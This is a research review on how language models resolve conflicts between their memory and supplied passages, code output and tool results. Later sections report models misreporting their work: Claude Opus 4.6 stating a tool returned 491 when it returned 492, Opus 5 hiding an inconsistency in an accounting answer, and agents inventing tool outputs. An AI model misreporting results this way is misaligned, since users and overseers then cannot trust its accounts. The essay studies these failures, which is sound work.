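In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) first asked each model questions without supplying any documents. The model's reply is its memory answer, for example "Washington, D.C." to "What is the capital city of the USA?" They also had the model write out the background to each answer, and dropped any question where the model's reply was that it couldn't answer.

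The researcher then picks a rival answer of the same kind, such as London, and supplies a passage that supports it. The quickest way to make one is to swap the names in a true passage. In an example from Xie and colleagues, the edited evidence reads "London, USA's capital, has the Washington Monument." The rest of the sentence still describes Washington. A language model can also write a new passage that supports London throughout.

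Xie and colleagues added two checks. A separate model judged whether each passage supported its answer. To test whether each model's memory was firm, they also showed the model its own background text and asked the question again. If the answer changed, they dropped the question. Depending on the model, they dropped 2% to 17% of the questions from PopQA, a set of factual questions built from the database Wikidata.

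Finally, the researcher asks the question with the passage in the prompt and records whether the model answers Washington, London or something else. The usual summary is the memorization ratio:

memory answers / (memory answers + passage answers)

In one set of results in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021), the model gave the original answer 17% of the time and the swapped answer 47% of the time. The ratio of original answers to both kinds combined is therefore 17/64, or about 27%. This leaves out the remaining 36% of cases, when the model gave some other answer.

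Another limitation of the ratio is that a very low value may mean the model never knew the answer, as *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) points out. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) ran into this problem in *Memory vs. Context?*, which tested 31 open models. The smaller models almost never answered from memory on questions about who wrote a book, but several of them could not name a single author correctly even without a conflicting passage, so they had no memory for the passage to override.

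### From stubborn models to receptive ones

Longpre and colleagues further trained T5, a language model, to answer questions from a retrieved passage. They altered one passage to say that the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917, but the model still answered "Germany" when asked whom the US fought in the First World War. The researchers counted only questions that the model had answered correctly from the unaltered passage. A model trained on Natural Questions, a standard question set, kept the original answer up to 20% of the time, and one trained on questions about news articles did so up to 75% of the time.

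Much of this reliance on memory came from training. The models relied on memory most often for questions that matched or resembled those in training, and training with less relevant passages made them do so more. On familiar questions, the ratio also rose with model size, from under 15% for the smallest version of T5 to at least 50% for the largest. Adding swapped passages to the training data cut the ratio on the training questions from 29.5% to 2.6%.

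Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, tested models that read up to 100 passages at once. When every relevant passage contained the same false name, a model trained on 100 passages had a memorization ratio of only 3.6% on Natural Questions. The right answer had almost always appeared somewhere in its training passages, so the model had learned to copy from them. When the passages disagreed, the model tended to give the answer that matched its memory, and its confidence hardly fell.

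Xie and colleagues tested both kinds of passage on general-purpose chat models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4. The models often answered from memory when given passages with swapped names, but usually followed fluent passages written from scratch. The researchers then varied how many passages supported each side. The table gives the memorization ratios for PopQA.

| Passages for memory | Passages against | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Llama2-7B |
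|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3.7% | 8.9% | 2.6% |
| 1 | 2 | 30.0% | 50.3% | 34.6% |
| 1 | 1 | 43.0% | 65.4% | 58.4% |
| 2 | 2 | 63.3% | 75.4% | 65.1% |
| 2 | 1 | 86.2% | 91.0% | 83.7% |
| 2 | 0 | 99.8% | 99.8% | 91.7% |

Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias, and GPT-4's results support the term. When the evidence was balanced, GPT-4 sided with memory about two-thirds of the time, whereas a reader with no preference would do so half the time. The evidence for ChatGPT is weaker, because it chose the rival answer more often than its own when given one passage on each side. Llama2-7B's results with one passage on each side depended heavily on the order of the passages. It sided with memory 33% of the time when the passage supporting memory came first and 83% when it came second.

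A model that favors its memory over supplied text may also be keeping a wrong answer. Without documents, GPT-4 got about half of the PopQA questions wrong, and the experiment still included those questions.

#### Real documents

In most of these experiments the model was right and the passage was wrong, but people usually add documents to a model's context because the model may be wrong and the documents right. *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2024) kept only questions that the model had got wrong from memory and for which a real document gave the right answer. One question asked which disease the inventor Nikola Tesla contracted in 1873. The model answered malaria, but the document says cholera.

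The three main models kept their wrong answers in only 0.1% to 6.2% of cases, depending on the model and the question set. Llama2-7B switched to the correct answer 77% of the time on average and to a different wrong answer about 21% of the time, so it misread the document much more often than it ignored it. The models rarely kept their wrong answers partly because of the experiment's design. Models often hold their wrong answers weakly, and these models were prompted to extract the answer from the document.

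The model was more likely to keep its wrong answer when that answer also appeared somewhere in the document. For example, one model answered that Beyoncé headlined a Super Bowl halftime show. The document named Coldplay as the headliner but mentioned Beyoncé as a guest. To test this effect, Kortukov and colleagues added the model's wrong answer after the document, labelled "Unrelated text". On one question set, this raised the share of wrong answers that Llama2-7B kept from 0.4% to 12.0%. Web pages that correct an error often repeat it, so search results could have the same effect.

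#### Confidence and the size of the error

*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested whether a model's choice between its memory and a supplied passage depends on how sure the model is and how wrong the passage is. The study used 1,294 questions about subjects such as drug doses, sports records and place names, and altered the answer in each supporting passage by varying amounts. For example, the correct maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine was 30 mg, but GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory. It changed its answer to match the passage when the passage gave the correct 30 mg or a false 45 mg, but returned to 20 mg when the passage gave 3, 12 or 300 mg.

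Across the whole test, models followed a passage less often when it was further from the truth or when they had assigned a higher probability to their own answer. For every 10-percentage-point rise in that probability, the chance of following the passage fell by between 1 and 4.5 percentage points. Even at the steepest rate, a completely certain model would follow the passage only 45 percentage points less often than one with no confidence.

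When only the memory answer was right, GPT-4o still took the passage's answer 60.8% of the time, and Claude 3 Opus did so 31.3% of the time. When only the passage was right, both followed it about 90% of the time. (The paper also lists a "context bias" of exactly half the first two figures, apparently because it divides by twice as many questions.)

GPT-4o's 60.8% does not prove that the model relied on passages too much. Without a passage, it answered only 47% of the questions correctly, so if an agent should follow the more accurate source, GPT-4o should usually follow any source that is right more than 47% of the time. The test also contained far more false passages than a model would normally encounter. A better criticism is that GPT-4o had useful information and did not use it. Wu and colleagues compared the probabilities of the model's answers with and without the passage, each relative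 to the usual range for answers of that kind, and chose the answer that ranked higher. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4%, but it also kept wrong answers from memory more often.

### What the task requires

In most of these experiments the model had to answer from the passage, so a model that answered from memory was disobeying its instructions as well as disagreeing with the passage. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) puts the same conflicts into different tasks. If the passage names London as the American capital, the model should answer "London" when asked to copy out the relevant sentence or to answer only from the passage. It should answer "Washington" when asked to use its own knowledge, and give both answers with an explanation when asked to weigh the passage against that knowledge.

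The researchers used questions with more than one defensible answer and identified the answer each model favoured. They then showed the model a passage that supported its answer, a real passage that supported another answer, or a rewritten passage with an implausible answer. Conflict had little effect on copying, but a large effect when GPT-5.2 had to answer from its own knowledge. The model gave its favoured answer 89.2% of the time when the passage supported it, 33.7% when a real passage supported another answer, and 71.8% when the rewritten passage gave an implausible one.

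The opposite failure also occurred. When GPT-5.2 had to answer only from the passage, its accuracy was about 31 points lower with implausible passages than with passages that matched its memory. Stronger instructions raised or lowered overall performance but did not remove the differences in performance between types of passage.

Models that grade other models' work can fail in the same way. In one test, a passage recommended treating toothache with motor oil, and a model reported this accurately. The grader, GPT-4o, only had to decide whether the response matched the expected answer, that toothache can be treated at home, but it marked the response wrong because the advice was dangerous. So an overseer who uses one model to check whether another has reported a source faithfully could get a judgement about the source instead.

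### Three conditions that might explain the results

In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) argues that the earlier studies seem to disagree only because they tested different situations, or regimes. When a model is given only one passage, the outcome should depend mainly on how coherent the passage is. When the model's own answer is also an option, the outcome should depend on how well the model has learned the fact. When the instructions specify which source to use, they should largely determine the outcome.

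He tested five models on PopQA questions, each paired with a one-sentence false statement. In one condition, the statement stood alone. In a second, the user's message also told the model its earlier answer. In a third, the model's earlier answer appeared in its own turn, and the user then said that a new source disagreed. In the fourth, which covered 100 of the questions, the prompt told the model to use its own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors. The table shows how often each model followed the false statement.

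| Model | Statement alone | User reports earlier answer | Earlier answer in model's own turn | Told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 94.2% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 98.2% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 97.1% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 80.2% | 53.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 70.0% | 72.5% | 50.6% |

The instruction had a very large effect on the first three models. Knowledge of the fact also mattered, at least when the model had already answered. When its earlier answer appeared in its own turn, GPT-5.5 followed the false statement on 94.6% of questions about the least-viewed Wikipedia subjects and 71.0% of questions about the most-viewed ones. Claude's rate dropped by almost the same amount, while Gemini's hardly changed.

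#### The quoted figures

The puzzle Jeripity Venkata sets out to solve rests partly on misquoted numbers. He reports that Longpre and colleagues' models ignored the document about 47% of the time. Their text does not give that rate, only the maximums of 20% and 75%. Chen and colleagues' summary of the same work does include 47%, but as the share of cases in which the model *followed* the altered passage. He may have reversed the figure's meaning.

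He compares this with a figure of about 96% for how often Xie and colleagues' models followed a fluent passage. That figure matches ChatGPT's result on PopQA with two false passages, where the memorization ratio was 3.7%, but other models and question sets gave different results. He then describes a 49-point gap between the two studies, but he subtracts a rate of keeping to memory from a rate of following the passage. Converting the memorization ratios of 27% and 3.7% to rates of following the passage gives 73% and 96%, a gap of 23 points between very different models.

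Two smaller errors also affect the argument. In his discussion of safety, he gives GPT-5.5's 94.6% as the rate for well-known facts, but in his results it is the rate for obscure ones. He also says that Xie and colleagues' paper and a 2024 paper by Augenstein contradict each other, but the identifier he lists for the Augenstein paper belongs to Xie and colleagues' paper. The two results therefore seem to come from different experiments in the same paper.

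#### Whether the explanation holds

Good evidence that coherence matters comes from other studies, since Jeripity Venkata did not vary the coherence of his statements. Xie and colleagues did, using the same models throughout. When Fouilhé and colleagues later replaced a one-sentence false claim with a fluent passage, all 31 of their models followed the false claim more often, by a median of 19 points.

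However, fluent text may also affect models' answers for reasons other than how convincing it is. Fouilhé and colleagues also put a paragraph about plant cells between the false claim and the question. This irrelevant text raised the rate at which one Pythia model followed the claim from 29% to 93%. In other model families, the same paragraph sometimes lowered the rate, by as much as 39 percentage points.

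His explanation of Chen and colleagues' results is less successful. He attributes their very low memorization ratios to the number of passages, which he thinks overwhelms memory. But when they gave a model trained on 100 passages only one passage at test time, its ratio was 1.5%, even lower than with 100. On a second question set, the number of passages had some effect, and the ratio was 13.3% with one passage and 8.5% with 100. A model trained on a single passage had a ratio of 34.8% on that set, so most of the drop from 34.8% to 8.5% came from training.

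The second regime also combines situations that may work differently. Xie and colleagues gave the model a passage defending its answer, whereas Jeripity Venkata gave it only the answer itself. The first supplies new evidence and the second creates pressure to be consistent. DeepSeek also complicates his claim that instructions are the strongest influence. Its earlier answer reduced its rate of following the false statement by 43 points, and the instruction to use its own knowledge reduced it by only 29. (About a quarter of DeepSeek's replies after the earlier answer gave neither answer, so not all of that drop was loyalty to memory.)

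Jeripity Venkata's results for the instruction to use one's own knowledge seem to conflict with those of Sun and colleagues. In his tests, GPT-5.5 followed the false statement only 6% of the time, while in theirs, GPT-5.2 abandoned its own answer in most cases. Differences between the models may explain some of this gap, and so may differences between the passages. Sun and colleagues used real passages on disputed questions, while Jeripity Venkata drew false answers at random from the right category, which produced implausible claims, such as that an ancient Assyrian king was the father of the American politician Rand Paul. His prompt also warned the model about errors. No experiment has tested these explanations separately.

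Finally, small changes in wording can matter as much as any of the three conditions. Fouilhé and colleagues gave Qwen3-14B a false statement about a country's capital, followed by an ordinary question, and it never gave the memorized answer. When they replaced the question with an unfinished sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of", it gave the memorized answer 95% of the time. The facts were the same in both versions, and neither included an instruction about which source to use. The prompts were raw text without the usual chat format, so the effect may be smaller in normal use.

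The three regimes are therefore a useful checklist before comparing two studies, but they don't yet let anyone predict how often a given model will follow a given passage.

### The competition inside the model

Some researchers have looked inside models to see how an answer from memory competes with one from the supplied text. A language model processes text in layers. In each layer, attention heads move information from earlier words to later ones, while feed-forward blocks process each word separately. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) studied these components in older open models, using prompts about capital cities of the form "The capital of the USA is London. What is the capital of the USA?"

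They first switched off groups of components and measured how the probability of the answer changed. In GPT-2 XL, the feed-forward blocks mattered most in the early layers, where they seem to add stored knowledge to each word. Attention mattered most in the middle and late layers, where it carries information to the last word of the prompt, from which the model produces its answer.

Next, they stopped the last word from receiving information from particular earlier words. When the model was answering from memory, blocking information from the false capital made the memory answer more likely, and blocking information from the country's name in the false statement made that answer less likely. This suggests the model uses "USA" to retrieve "Washington", but copies "London" directly from the text. The conflict arises when the two signals meet in the later layers.

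To find the heads responsible, Jin and colleagues gave each one an importance score:

I = average of |H · ∂L/∂H|

Here H is the head's output and L is the model's loss on a chosen answer, which is lower when the model assigns that answer a higher probability. The score is high if small changes to the head's output would strongly affect the answer's probability. They calculated the score for both the memory answer and the passage's answer, and subtracted one from the other. They used the name "memory heads" for heads that scored higher for the memory answer, and "context heads" for those that scored higher for the passage's answer.

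The score ignores sign, so it shows that a head matters but not whether it helps or hinders. The researchers chose which heads to remove using path patching, a more direct method that traces the effect of one head while limiting interference from the others. Removing groups of context heads raised the average use of memory across eight models from 49.7% to 93.7%, and removing memory heads raised the average use of the passage from 50.3% to 88.8%. These heads therefore have some causal influence on the outcome, at least for simple questions in models of up to 13 billion parameters.

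#### Heads that change roles

The division of labour is less neat than the names suggest. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) found that the same component can carry both contextual information and parametric memory, which it calls superposition. According to Fouilhé and colleagues' account of that work, a head can switch roles when the conflict changes only slightly.

One of Jin and colleagues' experiments suggests how this could happen. They gave GPT-2 XL two statements, one with the true capital and one with a false capital, and it chose the true one 97.6% of the time. Adding one sentence had left the answer unchanged, but the model now copied it from the true statement instead of retrieving it through the country's name. A head that copies text would support the false answer in the first prompt and could support the true one in the second.

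This makes it risky to act on a single head. Removing a head that carries both kinds of information weakens both, and a head chosen on one set of prompts may function differently on another. The effects of changing several heads are also not additive. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* therefore proposes a method that runs the model twice to account for this overlap, and reports consistent improvements on 11 datasets.

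*Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) presents a similar view of a related problem, in which a model's memory contains two incompatible answers. In four models, the conflict appeared in the last few layers, and the number of heads that had to be changed to control it depended heavily on the method. The evidence pointed to several circuits that retrieve different pieces of knowledge, rather than a single circuit that settles conflicts. The prompt seemed to determine which circuit produced the strongest signal. If so, this would help explain why a few words such as "of course" can reverse the outcome.

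### From passages to tool results

A tool result enters the model's context as text, just as a passage does, so an attention head that copies answers from passages can presumably copy them from tool results too. Xie and colleagues treated retrieval as a kind of tool and warned that a malicious tool could easily deceive a model. But none of these experiments had the model call a tool and receive the result.

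An agent may already have written down an answer, or some reasoning towards one, before it calls a tool. Its situation then resembles the condition in which the model's earlier answer appeared in its own turn, and GPT-5.5 became less willing to accept a contradiction. GPT-5.5 barely reacted when the user's message reported the same earlier answer, so the place where a piece of text appears can matter as well as what it says. Tool results have their own place in the conversation, and passages pasted into a user's message do not show how models treat it. (A later section covers a direct comparison of the same content delivered by a tool, a user and a document.)

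The agent also chooses when to call the tool. If it searched only when it was unsure, most conflicts would involve weak memories, and it should usually follow the result, as Kortukov and colleagues' models did. But models' confidence doesn't reliably predict when they search, so an agent may also receive results that contradict things it knows well.

The form of a tool's result also affects which findings apply. A search tool may return several pages that disagree, which is close to what Xie and colleagues tested. A calculator returns a bare number, with no surrounding text to make it more or less convincing, so the findings about coherence barely apply. ClashEval's finding about the size of an error is more likely to apply, if the agent has a rough idea of the right answer.

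Training may be the most important difference. Longpre and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both found that models relied less on memory after training on passages that reliably contained the answer. Anthropic trains Claude on successful runs with common tools, which could similarly teach it to rely on tool results over memory. This would help as long as the tools work, but it would be harmful when they fail. These studies did not test whether training on tool use has this effect.

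The sensitivity to wording also limits what an agent can truthfully say about itself. An agent that says it follows supplied text over its own memory might be right for some wordings of a question and wrong for others. To find out whether the claim holds for a particular tool, a researcher would have to test the agent with the instructions, message format and kind of result it encounters when using that tool.

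## Calculator and code results that agents ignore or misreport

A model that uses a calculator or code interpreter makes the call itself and then reads the result, whereas in the experiments with passages it was given the conflicting text. Faults are also easier to identify in mathematics, because a problem usually has one right answer. A researcher can compare that answer with the tool's output, the agent's final answer and the agent's account of the output.

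### Models that overrule their own code

In *When to Trust Tools?*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) studied models that solve mathematics problems by alternating between written reasoning and Python code, reading each program's output before they continue. The main analysis covered ToRL, VerlTool, SimpleTIR and Effective CIR, four 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 trained by reinforcement learning to use code in this way.

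In one problem, a is the smallest distance between the origin and the curve y = ½x² − 9, and the task is to find a². The squared distance from the origin to a point on the curve is x² + (½x² − 9)². Substituting u = x² gives u²/4 − 8u + 81, which has a minimum of 17 at u = 16. The model got 18 in its written reasoning. It wrote that it would verify this with Python "to ensure the accuracy of the result", and the program printed 17. The model then reworked the steps by hand, got 18 again, concluded that its manual calculation had been correct, and answered 18.

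The model called the tool to check its work, then treated the failed check as the tool's mistake. Its second attempt by hand was poor evidence, because repeating the same steps tends to repeat the same error. The program used a different method, so its answer deserved more weight. But the model did not misreport anything, because it never claimed that the program had printed 18.

Xu and colleagues use the term "Tool Ignored" for cases where a tool's correct result conflicts with the model's reasoning, but the model keeps its own answer and gets the question wrong. They had a language model classify more than 32,000 solutions. Between 40% and 60% of the wrong solutions, depending on the model, contained a conflict between the reasoning and the tool result. In more than half of the conflicts, the model followed its reasoning. "Tool Ignored" accounted for at least 15% of errors for each of the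 four models on each of four problem sets.

These are shares of errors, so their effect on accuracy depends on how many errors a model makes. ToRL correctly answered 82.2% of the questions in MATH-500, a standard test. If it ignored a correct result in 15% of its errors, it did so on about 2.7% of all questions. On the harder Minerva set, it answered 33.5% correctly, so the same 15% would be about 10% of all questions.

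A model that always followed its code would have got these questions right but others wrong, because some of the programs it writes are faulty. The count of ignored results includes only wrong answers, so it leaves out cases in which a model correctly rejected its program's output. Xu and colleagues propose a remedy based on the model's confidence in its code. When they set it so that the models trusted nearly every result, accuracy was clearly lower than when the models trusted only results from code they had written with high confidence. Models can also make the opposite mistake and accept the output of corrupted code tools.

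The study's largest models had 32 billion parameters, and its analysis of ignored results covered only the 7-billion-parameter models. It is therefore unclear how often leading models ignore the results of correct code.

### How often tools and memory disagree

Cheng and colleagues use a broader definition. In their study, a tool-memory conflict exists whenever a model answers a question differently with and without tools:

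f(q) ≠ f(q; T)

Here q is the question, T is the set of tools and f is the model's answer. A conflict counts even if the model does not see both answers, so the conflict rate measures how often the two sources disagree. It does not measure how an agent would settle the disagreement.

Conflict rates ranged from 14.1% of questions for GPT-4o to 83.2% for an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 that the company Groq adapted for tool use. The paper gives an average of 49.8%, but the seven rates in its table average 39.9%. Conflicts were most common in mathematics and science and much rarer in the humanities and social sciences. The rate often exceeded 70% on arithmetic and algorithmic tasks, compared with 30% to 40% on common-sense reasoning.

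Cheng and colleagues attribute the high rates in mathematics to calculators being exact while models approximate. That would explain conflicts in which the tool is right, and for the three strongest models, the tool-based answer was the correct one two to three times as often as the answer from memory. For the other four models, the answer from memory was the correct one more often, presumably because they often used their tools badly. Groq's model was right only from memory on 38.1% of questions and only with the tool on 1.2%.

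The researchers also tried to measure which source a model prefers by showing it both of its answers and asking it to resolve the conflict. They defined memory bias as how often the model uses its memory when only the tool-based answer is right, and tool bias as how often it uses the tool-based answer when only memory is right. GPT-4o had a memory bias of 41.9% and a tool bias of 41.7%. Taken at face value, these figures mean that GPT-4o chose the wrong source about two times in five and had no preference for either.

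However, the published figures can't be the quantities the paper defines. GPT-4o's two biases add up to 83.6%, exactly the share of questions on which its two answers did not conflict. The sum also matches that share for five of the other six models, and differs by 0.2 points for the last. If the biases were probabilities measured on separate groups of conflicts, they would add up to that share only by coincidence. The paper also concludes that QwQ almost never defers to tools, which should put its memory bias near 100%, but the published figure is 24.5%.

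The biases therefore do not show which source wins, and the paper does not break them down by subject.

### Skipping a tool, ignoring it and inventing details

In *ToolFailBench*, Soni (2026) observed what agents do after a tool returns a result. The benchmark has 1,000 tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. An agent needs a tool for 750 of them and should answer the other 250 directly. Most of the tools look things up, such as share prices, court decisions or drug information. The tools are simulated, and Soni chose their results to differ from what a model would probably say from memory. If an agent's answer contains one of these planted values, the value must have come from the tool.

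An agent can fail a task that requires a tool in three ways. It can skip the tool, call it but not use the result, or use the result but add details the tool did not return, such as a filing date or a safety flag. A fixed rule and two language models each classified every response, and the majority classification was final. The table shows some of the 19 models. Each figure is a percentage of the tasks that required a tool.

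| Model | Used the result properly | Skipped the tool | Ignored the result | Invented details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 86.3 | 11.8 | 1.7 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 79.3 | 19.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3 | 15.6 | 4.4 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 79.1 | 14.2 | 5.5 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.6 | 24.2 | 11.2 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.3 | 20.6 | 30.4 | 1.6 |

Most models failed mainly by not calling the tool. When they did call it, they usually used the result. GPT-5.4 Mini ignored 6.4% of the results it received and Claude Sonnet 4.5 ignored 5.2%, but the smaller Llama model ignored 38%. Qwen3.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini had similar overall scores, each using the tool properly about 79% of the time, but Claude ignored results nearly seven times as often as Qwen, and GPT-5.4 Mini about eight times as often.

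How often an agent calls tools is a poor guide to how much it relies on the results. The smaller Llama model called a tool on 98% of the questions that didn't need one, yet it ignored results more often than any other model. Within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, larger models ignored fewer results than smaller ones, but the larger of the two Gemma 4 models ignored slightly more than the smaller. Size was not the only factor, because the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 ignored results on 5.1% of tasks, compared with 11.2% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama.

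How often models ignored results also seemed to depend on the subject. Soni found that the median model, excluding the two Llama models and using only the fixed rule, ignored results on 12.2% of the finance tasks and 0.7% of the cybersecurity tasks. One possible reason is that models learned plausible share prices and company valuations in training and use these instead of the tool's figures. The scoring may also explain some of the gap, because the fixed rule counts a result as ignored when the expected value is missing from the answer and can therefore penalise an agent that gives the right figure in a different form. The rule and the two judges agreed least on finance, with a score of 0.51 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.71 on cybersecurity.

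The benchmark counts following the tool as correct in every task. This is reasonable for a share price, which changes daily, but less obviously so for a law or medical guideline that the agent knows well. The agent also could not investigate a suspicious value, because it could not call more tools after reading the first result.

Ignored results were rarer here than the mathematics study might suggest, although the two studies cannot be compared directly because one reports shares of tasks and the other shares of errors. The mathematics models had often already worked out an answer and used code to check it, whereas the agent in Soni's tasks usually called the tool before committing to an answer. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 likewise resisted a contradictory statement more when their own earlier answer was in the conversation.

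The categories do not record whether an agent that ignored a result told the user so. It might have explained that the price looked wrong, or it might have presented its own price as the tool's. Two small models left out of the main comparison, GLM-4 9B and Mistral 7B, did credit tools with figures that no tool had returned. Neither made a successful tool call on the tasks that required one, yet some of their answers gave a plausible figure introduced by "Per" and a tool's name. The software that reads Mistral's requests may have missed some attempted calls, but those attempts would not have given the model any figures to report.

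### A right answer and a false report

Claude Opus 4.6, a much stronger model, has misreported a tool result while getting the answer right. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes an audit in which another AI model set up test scenarios and simulated the tools. In one scenario, a tool returned 492 as the answer to a mathematics problem whose correct answer was 491. Opus 4.6 told the user that the tool had returned 491.

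The model was right not to rely on the tool, but it should have said that the tool had returned 492 and that this looked wrong. A user who needs only the number still has the correct one, but the false report would lead someone testing the program to conclude that it works. They might later use it on a problem whose answer nobody knows. A test that scores only final answers would give Opus 4.6 full marks. To catch the false report, the tester has to compare the model's account with the tool's actual output.

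Conversely, the model that answered 18 was wrong, but its work showed that the program had printed 17.

Anthropic describes the 491 case as part of a pattern in which Opus 4.6 typically claimed that a tool had returned the more expected result when the actual result was inaccurate or surprising. Misrepresenting tool results was also among the most common kinds of concerning behaviour in an automated review of several hundred thousand transcripts from the model's training. Anthropic gives no rate and cautions that these transcripts largely show behaviour that was still changing, so they are not a direct guide to the released model.

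#### The answer computed before the call

Anthropic used an attribution graph to trace how the model produced the 491. The graph maps how features inside the model affected one another and the model's choice of what to write next. Features are patterns in a model's internal activity that each respond to something recognisable, and researchers can find them by training a second network to break that activity down. One feature here responded to numbers ending in 92, and another to numbers ending in 91.

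The graph showed two competing influences. The model had worked out an answer, 491, while reading the description of the program in the user's message, before calling the tool. A model can do this without writing anything down, because its internal representation of the text can hold intermediate results for later use. The tool then returned the actual result, 492. When the model reported the tool's output, attention to the tool result made 492 more likely, but attention to the earlier computation had a stronger effect in favor of 491, so the model wrote 491.

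This resembles the competition between memory heads and context heads in older models, except that Opus 4.6 had calculated its answer from the question rather than recalling a fact from training. That answer would have been appropriate to use if the model had been stating the solution to the problem. But it also influenced what the model wrote about the tool's result, where only the tool's output was relevant.

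The graph explains how the substitution happened without any plan to mislead the user. It does not explain why the earlier computation had the stronger effect, and Anthropic says only that the model represented the correct answer robustly. The graph also doesn't show how far a tool's result must be from the model's own answer before the model reports the tool's result accurately.

#### Signs that the model registered the mismatch

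After the model wrote 491, internal features associated with deception, false information and deliberate errors became active. Anthropic then applied an activation oracle, a version of the model trained to describe in words what internal activity represents. One of its descriptions for the position just after 491 was "The assistant is about to complete a deceptive response." The researchers also had the model write the user's next message, and it produced replies such as "hold on, are you sure the output is 491?"

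Anthropic concludes that the model wrote 491 because it attended to the answer it had already computed, not because it intended to deceive. It also concludes that the model then noticed the discrepancy and interpreted its own behaviour as misleading, or even deceptive.

The evidence for the first conclusion is fairly good. The graph shows a sufficient cause that involves no intention, and the signs of deception Anthropic relies on came after the 491, so they could not have caused it. But the published graph covers only one episode, and other misreports in the pattern may have had other causes.

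The second conclusion is less certain. Researchers name features after the examples that activate them, and a feature labelled "deception" may respond to any statement that doesn't fit the context. The oracle's descriptions are also imprecise. One describes the assistant as attempting to give "a subtly wrong answer", although 491 was correct as arithmetic and wrong only as a report of the tool's output. The imagined user's doubt could be a reaction to either. Still, all three methods suggested that something about the statement was wrong. If so, the model had the information it needed to correct itself in the next sentence.

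Anthropic found no evidence that the habit leads to other kinds of deception. It raises the possibility as a theoretical concern because, in other experiments, models trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour behaved badly much more widely.

### Measurements in later system cards

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview followed in April. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of its findings, the audit of the model tracked faults including "input hallucination" and "disclaiming tool results". Mythos Preview scored better than any earlier Claude model on nearly every measure of honesty, but this general improvement does not establish that misreported tool results became rarer.

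Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) defined input hallucination as inventing or materially misrepresenting the contents of files, tool outputs or earlier user messages. An investigator model ran about 3,200 sessions with each Claude model compared, and a judge model scored them. Opus 5's average score for input hallucination was slightly worse than the earlier models', but the difference was within the range expected from chance. On every other measure of misleading users, Opus 5 did so about as often as the earlier models or less often.

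This is only a partial follow-up to the 491 case. The score combines tool outputs with files and user messages, so a change in one could hide a change in another. The judge also scored every session on nearly every measure, including sessions that gave the model little opportunity to misreport. Anthropic therefore advises using the scores to compare models, not as absolute rates. Unlike the Opus 4.6 card, the Opus 5 card has no separate section on misrepresented tool results.

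Another test in the same card measures behaviour closer to what Opus 4.6 should have done. Anthropic asked Opus 5 to analyse a dataset using a small codebase it was given. Either the data contained a planted flaw or the code handled the data badly, for example by turning broken measurements into zeros. Opus 5 pointed out the problem every time, as did Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5. These models can evidently tell a user that a program's output is unreliable, at least when the error is obvious. The test does not show whether they would report a wrong result accurately when they already had the right answer.

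Anthropic reviewed about 1.5 million training episodes and found some in which Opus 5 still made up the output of code it had not run. The company does not say how many.

Monitoring of the model's use inside the company also found a case that contrasts with the 491, though it involved no tool. On a multiple-choice accounting question, Opus 5 subtracted 2,400 from 5,700 and got 3,300, which was not an option. In its private reasoning, it tried to guess which option the answer key had marked as correct. It then decided to leave total liabilities out of its answer because including the figure would have exposed the inconsistency. The user saw a subtraction that appeared to give about $3,600.

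Here the model wrote out its intention to mislead in its reasoning, whereas Anthropic needed an attribution graph to explain the 491. Anthropic found answers at least this misleading about how the model reached them in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored. That figure counts only cases the monitoring caught, and in many of the monitored responses the model had no reason to hide a calculation.

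## Search agents that answer from memory

When a program prints a number, anyone can compare it with the agent's answer, but a search is harder to follow. The agent guesses at an answer, writes queries, chooses which results to open and then answers, sometimes after dozens of queries. It can rely on parametric memory at any of these steps, and the final answer may look the same whether or not it does.

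Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, describe a question that gave several clues to Idaho and whose correct answer was the mountain bluebird. One clue was that the place borders a region of a neighbouring country. GLM 5.1 thought this could mean a place outside the United States, settled early on Uttarakhand in India, made the other clues fit, and answered with a Himalayan bird after 38 searches. Kimi K2.6 made about as many searches (37), but it tested one state after another against the clues and answered correctly.

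### What agents know before they search

*BrowseComp* is a set of questions meant to require long web searches. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports three tests of how much agents rely on memory to answer such questions. The first test removed the tools and counted a question as passed if at least one of a model's four attempts was right. Pass rates on BrowseComp ranged from 20.4% for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 44.5% for MiniMax M2.5. Tools added 49.4 points to DeepSeek's score and 28.5 to MiniMax's, so the two models finished about three points apart, although MiniMax had answered more than twice as many questions without them.

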